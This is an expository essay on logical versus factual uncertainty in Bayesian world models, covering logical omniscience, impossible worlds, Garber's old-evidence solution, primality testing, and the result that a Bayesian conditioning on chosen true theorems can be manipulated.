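# Logical and Factual Uncertainty in the World Models of Bayesian Agents

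## Logical and factual uncertainty, and what Bayesian models assume

An agent has factual uncertainty, often called empirical uncertainty, when it does not know how the world is and several answers are logically possible. It has logical uncertainty when it does not know something that already follows from what it accepts, such as the output of a program whose code it has read. Bayesian probability theory, the standard mathematical account of rational belief, handles factual uncertainty well, but in its usual form it cannot represent logical uncertainty.

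Suppose someone offers an agent two bets at even odds. One pays if a coin, already tossed and sealed in a box, shows heads. The other pays if the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd. The agent may well assign 50% to each, but it would have to do quite different things to improve on those estimates. For the coin, it must open the box or ask someone who has, because thinking harder won't help. For the digit, it needs no outside information, because it already knows what pi is and how to calculate it but hasn't done the work. (A laptop would produce that digit in well under a second, so take it as a stand-in for a calculation the agent lacks the resources to do.) Both examples are slightly adapted from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which adds that most practical doubts mix the two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may not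 know the load and may not have finished the stress calculation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and needs some graded confidence about what the program will do before any proof is available.

### World models and conditioning

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a Bayesian agent has a countable list of environments it might be in, a probability for each, and a planner that picks the actions that do best on average across the environments, weighted by their probabilities. The list and its probabilities are the agent's world model, and each environment on the list is a hypothesis. The agent's credence in a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement. Its prior is its credences before a new observation, and the likelihood, written P(E | H), is the probability of an observation E under a hypothesis H.

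When the agent learns something, it conditions. Its new credence in A after learning B is the old P(A and B) divided by P(B). For hypotheses and evidence the same rule takes the form of Bayes' theorem:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the coin is heads, and a friend who peeks into the box reports correctly four times out of five. This gives four possibilities: heads and a report of "heads" (0.4), heads and a report of "tails" (0.1), tails and a report of "heads" (0.1), and tails and a report of "tails" (0.4). When the friend says "heads", the agent sets the two possibilities with a "tails" report to zero and scales up the remaining 0.4 and 0.1 so that they sum to 1. Its credence in heads is then 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these steps zeroing and rescaling. It explains that rescaling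 is reasonable because the friend says "heads" in both remaining possibilities, so the report gives no reason to change the ratio between them.

### Where logical omniscience comes from

If a calculator that is also right four times out of five replaces the friend and displays "odd" for the digit of pi, the agent can't go from 0.5 to 0.8 again, as one would expect. The axioms of probability didn't allow it to assign 0.5 in the first place, because the digit's parity follows from the definition of pi, so the probability of "odd" must be 0 or 1.

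If A implies B, then every case in which A holds is also a case in which B holds. The cases in which B holds are therefore those with A plus whatever is left over, and since probabilities add up and are never negative,

$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \geq P(A)$$

Let A be the axioms of arithmetic, with a definition of pi, and let B be the true statement about the digit. A implies B, because a finite calculation derives B from A. If the agent is certain of A, then P(A) is 1, so P(B) is 1 and the false statement gets 0. Seeing the calculator's display then changes neither credence, because conditioning never changes a credence of 0 or 1. The same reasoning applies to every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues write that a perfect Bayesian is at least as sure of a true claim about a remote digit as it is that 1+1=2, and they trace this difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J.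 Good in 1950. Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent gives credence 1 to every logical consequence of what it is certain of.

The statistician Leonard Savage complained that, to comply with the theory, anyone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Hacking takes this passage as his starting point.

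People accept this assumption partly because nobody notices it in the problems to which Bayesians first applied the theory. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) describes a typical one, with two hypotheses about a coin's bias, twenty tosses, and logical relations that anyone who understands the set-up can see. There is also an argument from betting, which uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. An agent with credence 0.5 in "odd" will pay up to 50 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the digit is odd. If the digit is in fact even, the agent loses in every logically possible case, and a bookmaker who has done the calculation can sell it the ticket at no risk. It isn't obvious how much this should count against the agent, though, because a bookmaker who has looked in the box can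 take its money on the coin just as safely. The only difference is that the coin bet wins in some logically possible world while the digit bet wins in none, and the agent is in no position to tell that this is true of the digit bet.

### Why the trouble spreads to ordinary learning

The problem extends beyond mathematics to learning about things like coins and planets. Conditioning uses P(E | H), the probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation, and the agent has to know what the hypothesis implies to know that probability. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, call this the easiest way to see why omniscience matters.

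Suppose a screen shows digits one at a time, and an agent gives credence 0.5 to the hypothesis that they are random and 0.5 to the hypothesis that they are the digits of pi from the 87,653rd onwards. The first digit is a 7. The likelihood of this is 1/10 on the random hypothesis. On the pi hypothesis, it is 1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. The agent's credence in the pi hypothesis should therefore become either about 0.91 (0.5 divided by 0.55) or exactly 0, but an agent that hasn't calculated the digit doesn't know which. If it uses 1/10 as a placeholder, the two likelihoods are equal and its credence stays at 0.5. It then learns nothing from a quite informative observation, even though what determines the digits on the screen is a factual question.

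In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity entails the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for at least fifty years, and Newton's theory did not entail it. Einstein rightly became more confident in his theory. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, he had made no new observation, and an agent that conditions on no new evidence leaves its credences unchanged. A logically omniscient Einstein would have given the theory full credit for Mercury as soon as he wrote it down. The real Einstein had to derive the result first, and the standard rule for updating credences has no step for derivations.

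*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the mismatch by comparing probability to a scale and logic to a tree. The weights on the scale are possible worlds, and an observation removes some of them. The tree grows from its axioms and never finishes growing. An agent that has seen only part of the tree doesn't know which side of the scale a given weight belongs on.

### Hypotheses as programs

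So far a hypothesis has been anything that gives probabilities to observations. A more exact version, due to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, takes each hypothesis to be a computer program that generates the agent's observations as its output. The formula, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) has it, is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x^*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here x is the string of bits observed so far, U is a universal computer (one that can run any program), ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate the sum. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the agent divides M(x1) by M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Once the agent sees the next bit, it sets its credence in programs that printed the wrong bit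 to zero and rescales the rest, as before.

This world model contains uncertainty about which program is running but none about what any given program prints. To compute the sum, the agent must already know which programs have an output that begins with x, which is a logical question about every program. No computer can answer it in full, so M is uncomputable. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, plans with a prior of this kind and is also uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate such agents with Alexei, a player who can hold a whole video game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do if he pressed a given button.

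They contrast him with an agent smaller than its environment. Such an agent might know the true physics and the exact starting state of its universe. Its world model would then consist of a single hypothesis with credence 1, so it would have no factual uncertainty. It could still have logical uncertainty about what happens next, because it can't run the program fast enough to find out.

### Possible and impossible worlds

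Philosophers usually set up the same machinery with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* describes a world as a maximally specific hypothesis and learning as the elimination of worlds. If all the worlds are logically possible, every theorem is true in each of them, so a proof eliminates none of them and the agent is logically omniscient from the start.

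One remedy is to add impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) lists four definitions of the term, from "ways things could not have been" to worlds where a sentence and its negation both hold. The relevant ones for an agent with limited time are scenarios it still considers because it has not found the contradiction in them. For example, if the digit is even, one such scenario is a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold and the digit is odd. The agent can have its credence of 0.5 by assigning probability to both possible and impossible worlds.

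In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so if the agent drew every consequence inside such an impossible world, it would conclude that it wins a billion dollars there. Bloom and Demski point out the absurd result that, at credence 0.5, the bet on the digit would be worth half a billion dollars. The agent therefore has to leave some consequences undrawn. But if it draws none, nothing constrains its beliefs, and it can believe "it is raining and it is not raining."

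The natural compromise is to admit subtly impossible worlds and exclude blatant ones, whose impossibility the agent can expose in a single easy step of reasoning. Bjerring proves that this can't work if every world settles every sentence. Suppose a world has a hidden contradiction, so that a finite chain of easy steps leads from its sentences to an open contradiction. The world settles the conclusion of the first step, C, so it contains either C or not-C. If it contains not-C, one easy step from its own sentences contradicts it, so it is blatant. If it contains C, the same argument applies to the next step. Because the chain ends in an open contradiction, the world must be blatant. Excluding all blatant worlds therefore leaves only possible ones, which makes the agent logically omniscient.

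The result depends a good deal on the condition that worlds settle every statement. Pettigrew requires worlds to settle only the statements to which the agent currently gives a credence. If those statements don't include the intermediate steps of a long proof, the model can still allow a subtly impossible world. That seems a fair description of someone who has an opinion about a conjecture but none about the lemmas needed to prove it.

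### Three questions and three positions

People who ask whether logical uncertainty is "really different" may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one doesn't imply an answer to the others.

- Do the two uncertainties differ in kind? It seems that the coin could have landed the other way, whereas it is hard to say what it would be for the digit to be different. Bloom and Demski note that the contrast is less clean than it looks, since given the air currents and the muscles of the hand the coin had no chance of landing otherwise. We just find the alternative easier to imagine.
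- Do they need different update rules? Perhaps conditioning is right for the friend's report about the coin and wrong for the output of a calculation.
- Do they belong in the same model? An agent might keep a single stock of hypotheses for coins and digits together, or it might reserve its world model for coins and do its guessing about digits elsewhere.

Pettigrew, for instance, grants that deduction and observation are different sorts of input, but holds that both have the same effect on the agent, which is to rule out worlds it had left open. He therefore denies that they need separate update rules. Someone else could put coins and digits in one model and still update beliefs about them by separate rules. The best-known attempt at a separate rule for logic is logical induction. A logical inductor is an algorithm whose credences in unproved statements behave like prices in a betting market.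 They shift as the algorithm computes, and no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them without limit. One could also consistently think that conditioning on theorems works perfectly well, but keep theorems out of the world model because of the decisions an agent would make with them.

Three positions on what a world model should do with logical uncertainty have come out of this:

- Treat it like factual uncertainty: give the agent a prior over worlds, some of them impossible, and let it condition on a proof as it conditions on a glimpse of the coin.
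- Keep it out of the world model, which then contains only hypotheses about how the world is, and deal with the agent's limited computing power in some other part of the design.
- Model computations and physics jointly, so that each hypothesis covers what certain computations output as well as how the physical world depends on those outputs.

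## The case for treating both kinds of uncertainty alike

The simplest of the three positions starts from the view that a probability measures an agent's ignorance, whatever its source. I. J. Good argued for this with the example of chess, most fully in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977). Both players can see the whole position, and the rules determine whether White can force a win. A player still has a credence that White is winning, and it rises and falls as she works through the variations, although she gets no new information from outside. Good called probabilities that change through thought alone "evolving", and later "dynamic".

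On this view, the coin in the sealed box is more similar to the digit of pi than it seems. The coin has already landed, so if it shows heads, "tails" is false, and a credence of 0.5 in tails describes only the agent's information. The two cases call for different tools, but they don't need different theories of probability for that reason, just as astronomers and biologists don't need different theories because one group uses telescopes and the other microscopes.

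People who bet on a coin give each outcome half the probability without working out in detail a world in which it landed tails. It therefore seems a double standard to object to doing the same for "odd" and "even" on the grounds that a consistent world exists in which the coin landed tails, but none exists in which the digit has the wrong parity.

Treating both kinds of uncertainty alike also has a practical advantage, because an agent can use one theory to decide when to observe and when to calculate. Suppose a ticket costs 50 dollars and pays 100 if the digit is odd. If the agent buys it without calculating the digit, its expected profit is zero. If it calculates the digit first, it will buy only if the digit is odd, so half the time it makes 50 dollars and otherwise it loses nothing, for an expected profit of 25 dollars. It should therefore do the calculation if that costs less than 25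 dollars. If the ticket depended on the coin instead, the agent should likewise pay at most 25 dollars to open the box.

Savage wanted a theory that could do this. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), where he complained about the remote digit of pi, he also asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would end in paradox, but he couldn't prove it. His worry is understandable, because deciding whether a calculation is worth 25 dollars takes thought, so the agent should first decide whether that thought is worth its cost, and so on without end. Good answered that a rational person maximises expected utility after allowing for the cost of theorising, and uses judgement to stop the regress somewhere. This is sensible advice, but the theory doesn't determine where to stop.

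### From logical truths to recognised truths

Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) changes the usual axioms, which give probability 1 to every logical truth and add the probabilities of any two logically incompatible statements. In Hacking's version, the agent gives probability 1 to what it has recognised as true, and adds probabilities when it has recognised that two statements can't both hold. Likewise, the rule that B is at least as probable as A if A implies B applies only once the agent has recognised the implication. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may then give 0.5 to "odd" and 0.5 to "even" without breaking any rule. It has recognised only that exactly one of them is true, so the rules require just that the two probabilities sum to 1.

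Hacking calls a statement personally possible for someone who doesn't know that it is false. In the matching version of the Dutch book argument, a set of bets shows that an agent is irrational only if the agent loses in every case that is personally possible for that agent. By this test, the bet on the digit is no worse than the bet on the coin.

Much depends on what counts as recognising an implication. Imagine a proof of 200 lines, each of which follows from the one before by a step the agent finds obvious. If the agent counts as having recognised all 200 implications, its credence can't fall anywhere along the chain. It is certain of the first line, so it must be certain of the last, and the problem of logical omniscience returns. Hacking avoids this by setting a demanding standard for knowledge. On his account, a person can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw such inferences,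 yet not know q because they have never thought to put the two together. An agent must therefore count as recognising only the particular steps it has actually taken, not every application of a rule of inference it knows.

The logician Haim Gaifman made this idea more precise in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His agent has credences only in a finite set of sentences and their combinations, rather than in every sentence of arithmetic. Only the logical relations it has established with its limited deductive resources constrain those credences. When the agent proves something new or takes up a new question, the set and its constraints change. The probabilities are thus coherent locally, at a given stage of inquiry, and Gaifman accepts that they will change with the context.

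More recently, *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) combined probability with the theory of algorithms to say which bets on unproven statements are fair. It also discusses a financial version, in which traders with limited computing power look for arbitrage, a combination of trades that makes a riskless profit. This suggests a limit on the Dutch book argument, since an agent seems to have little reason to fear a losing combination of bets that nobody could find in a realistic amount of time.

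### Garber's treatment of old evidence

The best-known application is to the case of Einstein and Mercury, which Clark Glymour used in 1980 as an objection to Bayesianism. If H is general relativity and E is the advance of Mercury's perihelion, then P(E) was already 1 in 1915, and conditioning on E gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(H)}{1} = P(H)$$

Physicists regard the precession of Mercury's perihelion, which was known before general relativity, as some of the best early evidence for the theory, even though it seems that old evidence can never support a new theory.

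In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber proposed that Einstein learned the logical fact that the hypothesis H entails the evidence E, and that he could condition on this as on any other fact.

1. Start with an ordinary language of simple sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not", and add a new simple sentence L, which stands for "H entails E". The probability axioms treat L as they treat "it is raining", as a sentence with no internal structure, so the agent can be unsure of it.
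2. Make L behave like an entailment by requiring that P(H and L) = P(H and L and E). This builds in modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "H" and "H entails E" to "E". The agent gives no credence to a case in which H and L are true and E is false.
3. When someone derives E from H, condition on L.

Garber proved that an agent can obey this requirement for all such added sentences at once and still have credences strictly between 0 and 1 in the ones that propositional logic doesn't settle.

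Suppose that before the derivation Einstein's credence in H is 0.3. He thinks that L has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. The gap is reasonable, since a true theory of gravity ought to yield the correct orbit of Mercury, while a false one would do so only by luck. This gives four cases: H with L (0.18), H without L (0.12), L without H (0.14), and neither (0.56). The total credence in L is 0.32. Once he has the derivation,

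$$P(H \mid L) = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.14} = 0.5625$$

His credence in general relativity has nearly doubled, even though E had probability 1 throughout. If he had found instead that the theory does not entail E, his credence would have fallen to 0.12/0.68, or about 0.18. The method can also allow for mistakes in the algebra. If he is 95% sure of the derivation after checking it, he can average the two results with weights 0.95 and 0.05, which gives about 0.54.

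### Objections to Garber, and replies

Garber's argument shows that learning L can raise the agent's credence in H, but not that it must. The modus ponens requirement has no effect here, because the agent is already certain of E and so gives no credence to any case in which E is false. The requirement would still hold if the two conditional credences were swapped, so that L had probability 0.2 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. Learning L would then lower the agent's credence in H from 0.3 to 0.125. The increase therefore depends on the original values of 0.6 and 0.2, and the method includes no rule for choosing them.

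In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, published in the same volume as Garber's paper, Jeffrey gives conditions under which the credence in H has to rise. Let M be the sentence "H entails not-E". Since E is certain, H can't be true if M is. Jeffrey assumes that L and M exclude each other, that each has some credence, and that learning only that one of them holds (that H makes a definite prediction about E) would not lower the credence in H. If P(M) is 0.2, learning "L or M" raises the credence in H from 0.3 to 0.18/0.52, or about 0.35. Learning that L holds and not M then rules out the 0.2 of probability on M, where H was false, so the credence in H must rise again, to 0.18/0.32, or 0.5625.

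The assumption about definite predictions is easy to doubt. Many attempts to explain the advance of Mercury's perihelion had failed, and an agent might expect most new theories to predict it incorrectly. If P(M) is 0.4, learning "L or M" lowers the probability of H to 0.25, and Jeffrey's condition fails. Learning L would still raise the probability of H to 0.5625, so the condition is stronger than necessary for the conclusion.

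Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) replaced entailment with a looser relation, that a theory adequately explains the evidence. They distinguish four cases, according to whether H explains E and whether its main competitor does. They assume, in effect, that H is at least as credible in each case where it explains E as in any case where it doesn't, and usually more so. Averaging over the cases then shows that learning "H explains E" raises the probability of H. Sprenger proposed another general solution in the same year. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these solutions are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. Hartmann and Fitelson's premises, at least, are very close to their conclusion, and someone who doubted that explaining the perihelion should help general relativity would have little reason to accept them.

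Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* makes a more radical criticism. It argues that no solution of Garber's type can solve the problem and that classical Bayesianism has a straightforward answer. Howson follows Roger Rosenkrantz in holding that the likelihood of E under H depends on the content of H, not on whether anyone has observed E. If H entails E, the likelihood is 1, so E favours H when the rival theories make E improbable, even before anyone notices that it does.

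By 1925 physicists were certain of both L and E, so neither could raise their credence in H any further, yet they still called the perihelion evidence for general relativity. Howson's approach explains why and Garber's doesn't, which is a clear advantage. But Howson's approach assumes that the likelihoods are available, and Einstein had to work to get the one for H. Logical uncertainty concerns how a physicist's credence in H should change on the day he completes the derivation, not how strongly E supports H. Garber's proposal still seems broadly right about that change, even if the agent has to find its own conditional credences.

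### Testing for primes

Cryptographic software routinely conditions on the results of calculations. It needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and to find one it picks an odd number of that size at random and applies the Miller–Rabin test. Each round of the test chooses a random number called a base and does a short calculation, which the candidate either passes or fails. A prime always passes. A composite number, one with factors other than 1 and itself, passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases. Whether a number is prime is a purely logical matter, but the software stops after some number of rounds and treats a candidate that has passed them all as prime.

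A composite number passes k independent rounds of the test with probability at most (1/4)^k. This bounds the test's error rate, P(pass | composite). The probability that a number is composite given that it passed, P(composite | pass), also depends on a prior. About one in 355 odd 1,024-bit numbers is prime. With that as the prior, Bayes' theorem gives the following figures.

| Rounds passed | Error rate, at most | Credence that the number is prime, at least |
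|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.098% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 99.97% |

After four rounds the test errs less than once in 250 composites, and yet on these figures the number is still more likely composite than prime, because composites were so much more common to begin with. (Most composites fail far more often than the bound requires, so the true credences are higher.)

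This is a good case for the unified view. The agent has a prior for a mathematical statement and a likelihood for its evidence, and conditioning gives an answer that people rely on to protect their bank details. But it is also an unusually easy case compared with, for example, the parity of a distant digit of pi, for which nobody has a comparable test. The figure of one quarter comes from a theorem about how many bases a composite number passes for, and the software chooses its bases at random. The agent can therefore work out the likelihood without imagining a world in which a composite number is prime.

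The prior also depends on where the number came from. One in 355 is right for a number that the software drew at random, but not for one that a stranger sent and claimed was prime. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger's "semi-rigorous proofs" establish a theorem only with high probability because full certainty would be too expensive, and MacFie argues that a probability attached to such a theorem would also be partly subjective. Two mathematicians with different priors would agree on the table's second column but not on its third.

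### The explosion argument

The argument about the billion dollars appears to rule out a credence of 0.5 in "odd", whether or not we talk about worlds. Bloom and Demski present it roughly as follows. Let Q be the parity the digit does not have.

1. The agent doesn't know the parity, so its credence in Q is 0.5.
2. Q is logically false, and a logical falsehood implies everything, so Q implies that the agent wins a billion dollars.
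3. The agent's credence that it wins a billion dollars is therefore at least 0.5.
4. The bet is worth at least half a billion dollars.

Q can mean two things, and the argument fails on both. If Q is short for "the digit has the parity it doesn't have", the agent can see at once that it is a contradiction, so its credence in Q is 0 and step 1 is false. If Q instead names a particular sentence, say "the digit is odd" when the digit is in fact even, then steps 1 and 2 are true but step 3 doesn't follow. Step 3 relies on the rule that a consequence is at least as probable as what implies it, and under Hacking's repair that rule applies only when the agent has recognised the implication. The agent doesn't know that "odd" implies a billion dollars. It knows only that *if the digit is even*, "odd" implies a billion dollars, and that if the digit is odd, "even" does. To use either conditional, it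 must first find out the parity, and by then its credence in the false one is 0.

A similar argument would make a bet on the coin worth half a billion dollars. Let Q be whichever of "the coin shows heads" and "the coin shows tails" is false. In the weak sense of "if" that logicians use, any conditional with a false first part is true, so "if Q, the agent wins a billion dollars" is true. Nobody would pay half a billion dollars for the coin bet, because nobody knows which of the two statements Q is.

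The parallel is imperfect because the conditional about the digit is a theorem, so an agent that satisfied the classical axioms would be certain of it. The explosion argument proves that no agent can give 0.5 to a logical falsehood and also respect every valid implication. Defenders of the unified view accept this, which is why they changed the axioms. But it constrains how a machine should update. When the machine proves that the digit is even, it has to drop its credence in "odd" before it uses the fact that "odd" now implies everything. If it reversed the order, it would overbid by half a billion dollars.

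### Conditional credences between theorems

Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to the digit being odd and 0.05 to P = NP, the unproved claim that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one that it can solve quickly. The probability axioms then allow P(P = NP | the digit is odd) to be anything from 0 to 0.1. The axioms also allow a range of values for the probability of rain tomorrow given the result of a coin toss, but there the agent can choose a value because it knows that coins don't affect the weather. Critics say the agent has no comparable knowledge to use for the digit, because if the digit is in fact even, there is no consistent situation in which it is odd and no fact about what else would be true there.

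In this example, I. J. Good's chess player would probably treat the two statements as independent and answer 0.05, which seems reasonable because she knows of no connection between them. It is harder to assign a probability when the agent suspects a connection but can't work out what it is.

Primality testing offers an example. The generalised Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, implies that the Miller–Rabin test doesn't need random bases, because any number n that passes for every base up to 2(ln n)² is prime. For a 1,024-bit number, that means about a million bases. The agent's credence that this non-random test never fails, given the hypothesis, is therefore 1. The agent also needs a credence that the test never fails given that the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is in fact true, this second credence is about an impossible world. In that case, no theorem determines what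 it should be, and the agent will never get a correct proof that the hypothesis is false and then see how the test performs. But the second credence still affects what the agent believes now. If the agent's credence in the hypothesis is 0.9, its overall credence that the test never fails is 0.9 plus a tenth of the second credence, so the total can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.

That range is narrow enough to be acceptable. In general, though, an agent whose conditional credences are partly arbitrary has to worry about who chooses the theorems it sees.

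Logical uncertainty raises a further difficulty that doesn't arise with coins. An agent can think for as long as it likes about what a glimpse into the box would show without learning what is inside. But if it thinks carefully about how two mathematical statements bear on each other, it may accidentally prove one of them. Working out the prior and gathering the evidence are then the same activity, so the agent can't finish the first before it begins the second. Garber's method avoids this problem only because it takes the credences 0.6 and 0.2 as given.

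### What coherence means with impossible worlds

Letting an agent entertain impossible worlds makes it much easier for the agent to count as coherent. Hacking's standard requires that its bets avoid a loss in at least one case it still regards as possible, and an agent that has recognised hardly anything regards nearly everything as possible. It could give probability 0.9 to both "odd" and "not odd" and still pass the test, provided it hasn't noticed that the two conflict. Careless agents would therefore find coherence easier than careful ones, which is strange for a standard of rationality.

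Garber blocks this case by keeping the whole of propositional logic. His agent must be certain of every statement that is true merely because of how "and", "or" and "not" work. That is still an enormous demand, because the general method for checking such a statement is to go through every combination of true and false for its parts, and 100 parts have about 10³⁰ combinations. The agent must therefore be certain of some statements that no computer could check this way, yet it may be uncertain about arithmetic that a child could do. Gaifman's limit on resources is more realistic, but it sets different standards for different agents, and the standard for a single agent changes over time.

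In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead keep the classical standard, under which an agent unsure of a theorem is incoherent, and measure how incoherent it is. They use the loss that a fully informed bookmaker could guarantee, as a fraction of the stakes. The stakes can be measured in more than one way, but here they are the face value of the tickets. For example, an agent might have credence 0.7 that the digit is odd, with tickets that pay 100 dollars if it is. If the digit is even, the bookmaker sells the agent a worthless ticket for 70 dollars, and the rate of loss is 0.7. If the digit is odd, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for 70 dollars and collects 100, so the rate is 0.3. At a credence of 0.5 the rate is 0.5 either way, so an agent that wants to limit its worst-case rate of loss has a reason to choose 0.5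 without knowing the parity.

This keeps a fixed standard and still lets one say that some mathematical guesses are worse than others, which is hard to do under Hacking's version for an agent that has recognised very little. However, it gives up some of the symmetry between coins and digits. An agent with credence 0.5 in heads has a rate of zero, because no combination of bets on the coin loses whichever way it lands. If the agent has the same credence that the digit is odd, its rate is 0.5 until it does the calculation.

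## What happens when a Bayesian agent conditions on theorems

An agent that updates on a proof as it would on seeing the coin usually has little control over which theorems it sees, or in what order. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski found that someone who chooses the theorems can make the agent's credence in an open conjecture almost arbitrarily low or high, even if every theorem is true.

### Why a proof should count as ordinary evidence

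In most earlier models of logical uncertainty, the agent conditions on what it observes, but adjusts its credences by some other method when its theorem prover finds a proof. *The Two-Update Problem Part 2* points out that the two methods generally give different probabilities. Adding a statement to the axioms and then assigning probabilities is not equivalent to assigning probabilities first and then conditioning on the statement.

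This leads to a puzzle that Demski calls Paul Christiano's paradox of ignorance. Suppose an agent runs a theorem prover internally and can also see the screen of a second computer running the same program. If both find the same proof, the agent draws different conclusions from its own copy and from the screen, even though it knows the programs are identical.

Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* tries to remove the second way of learning. The agent conditions on the fact that a proof exists, wherever it found this out. The main argument for this is that an earlier self should endorse how a later self uses a proof.

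For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it will see a proof of some lemma tomorrow. Conditional on that, its credence in a certain conjecture is 0.3. However, it knows that its theorem-proving routine will set this credence to 0.6 when the proof arrives. Tomorrow a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the conjecture is true will be on sale for 50. If the proof arrives, tomorrow's agent will buy the ticket, which today's agent thinks would be worth only 30 dollars in that case. Today's agent therefore expects to lose 20 dollars with probability 0.5, and would pay up to 10 dollars to have the routine rewritten. If the routine conditioned instead, there would be nothing to rewrite. (The argument assumes that nobody rewards or punishes the agent for what it would have done if the proof had gone the other way.)

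Demski constructed a computable prior that learns from proofs in this way, but left open whether its credences converge as more proofs come in.

### A true theorem that halves the odds

Suppose an agent has a prior P over the sentences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose also that a program can calculate P, and that P is propositionally coherent, meaning that it respects "and", "or", "not" and "implies", as Garber's agent did. Finally, suppose that no theorem has credence 0, so the agent can condition on anything that somebody proves. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that, for any sentence x with credence strictly between 0 and 1, conditioning on some theorem will at least halve the odds of x, P(x)/P(not-x). The paper credits the proof mainly to Garrabrant.

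The proof first shows that there is a theorem y that the agent would doubt if it knew x, meaning that P(y | x) is at most 1/2. If there were no such theorem, every provable sentence would have a credence above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2, because its negation is provable. One could then write a program that takes any sentence s, calculates P(s | x), and answers "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This program would always finish, and it would answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, which no program can do.

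No program that always stops can tell provable sentences from refutable ones, even if it may give any answer on undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. A program can search for a proof and a disproof of a sentence s at the same time and report whichever it finds, but this search runs forever if s is undecidable.

To see why, suppose D is such a program. Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence G that amounts to "D answers 'no' to G".

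- If D answers "no", it does so after finitely many steps. Arithmetic can verify those steps, so G is provable and D should have answered "yes".
- If D answers "yes", arithmetic can verify that too, so G is refutable and D should have answered "no".

Logicians express this by saying that the provable and the refutable sentences are recursively inseparable. (If the agent can calculate its credences only approximately, the argument still works with a threshold slightly above 1/2, such as 0.51.)

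An adversary who wants to lower the agent's credence in x can go through the theorems of arithmetic until it finds a y with P(y | x) at most 1/2. It then shows the agent a proof of "x implies y". This is a theorem because y is one, and anything implies a true conclusion. If x is false, "x implies y" holds automatically, so the observation leaves all the credence in not-x in place. If x is true, "x implies y" holds only if y does, so at most half of the credence in x survives. Written out:

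$$\frac{P(x \mid x \to y)}{P(\text{not-}x \mid x \to y)} = \frac{P(x \text{ and } y)}{P(\text{not-}x)} \leq \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not-}x)}$$

Suppose the agent gives x and y a credence of 1/2 each and regards them as independent. Each of the four possible cases then has probability 1/4. Conditioning on the theorem "x implies y" eliminates the case where x is true and y is false. x is true in only one of the three remaining cases, so the agent's credence in x falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

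The agent's new credences satisfy the same assumptions as the old ones, so the adversary can find another y and lower the credence in x again. If each step exactly halves the odds, the credence in x goes from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9. After ten theorems it is 1/1025, even though the adversary has never lied and the agent has conditioned correctly each time.

It is sometimes reasonable to lower one's credence in a claim after learning what it implies. The Banach–Tarski paradox shows that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. Demski suggests that learning this may reduce someone's belief in the axiom. But y in the trick is a theorem, so x loses credence for implying something true. The adversary causes this loss by revealing that x implies y while withholding y, which it also knows. In the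 example with four cases, the agent's credence in x would have stayed at 1/2 if it had learned y itself, and would return to 1/2 if it proved y later.

### Pushing the credence back up

To raise the credence in x, the adversary applies the same method to not-x. It finds a theorem y with P(y | not-x) at most 1/2 and proves "not-x implies y". This at least doubles the odds of x. Six exact doublings take the credence from 1/9 to 8/9.

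The adversary can make money from this. When the credence is 1/9, it buys a ticket from the agent for 11.11 dollars that pays 100 if x is true. Once it has pushed the credence up to 8/9, it sells the ticket back for 88.89. It has then made 77.78 dollars without needing to know whether x is true, and can start again. (Logical inductors avoid this kind of unlimited loss to any efficiently computable strategy.)

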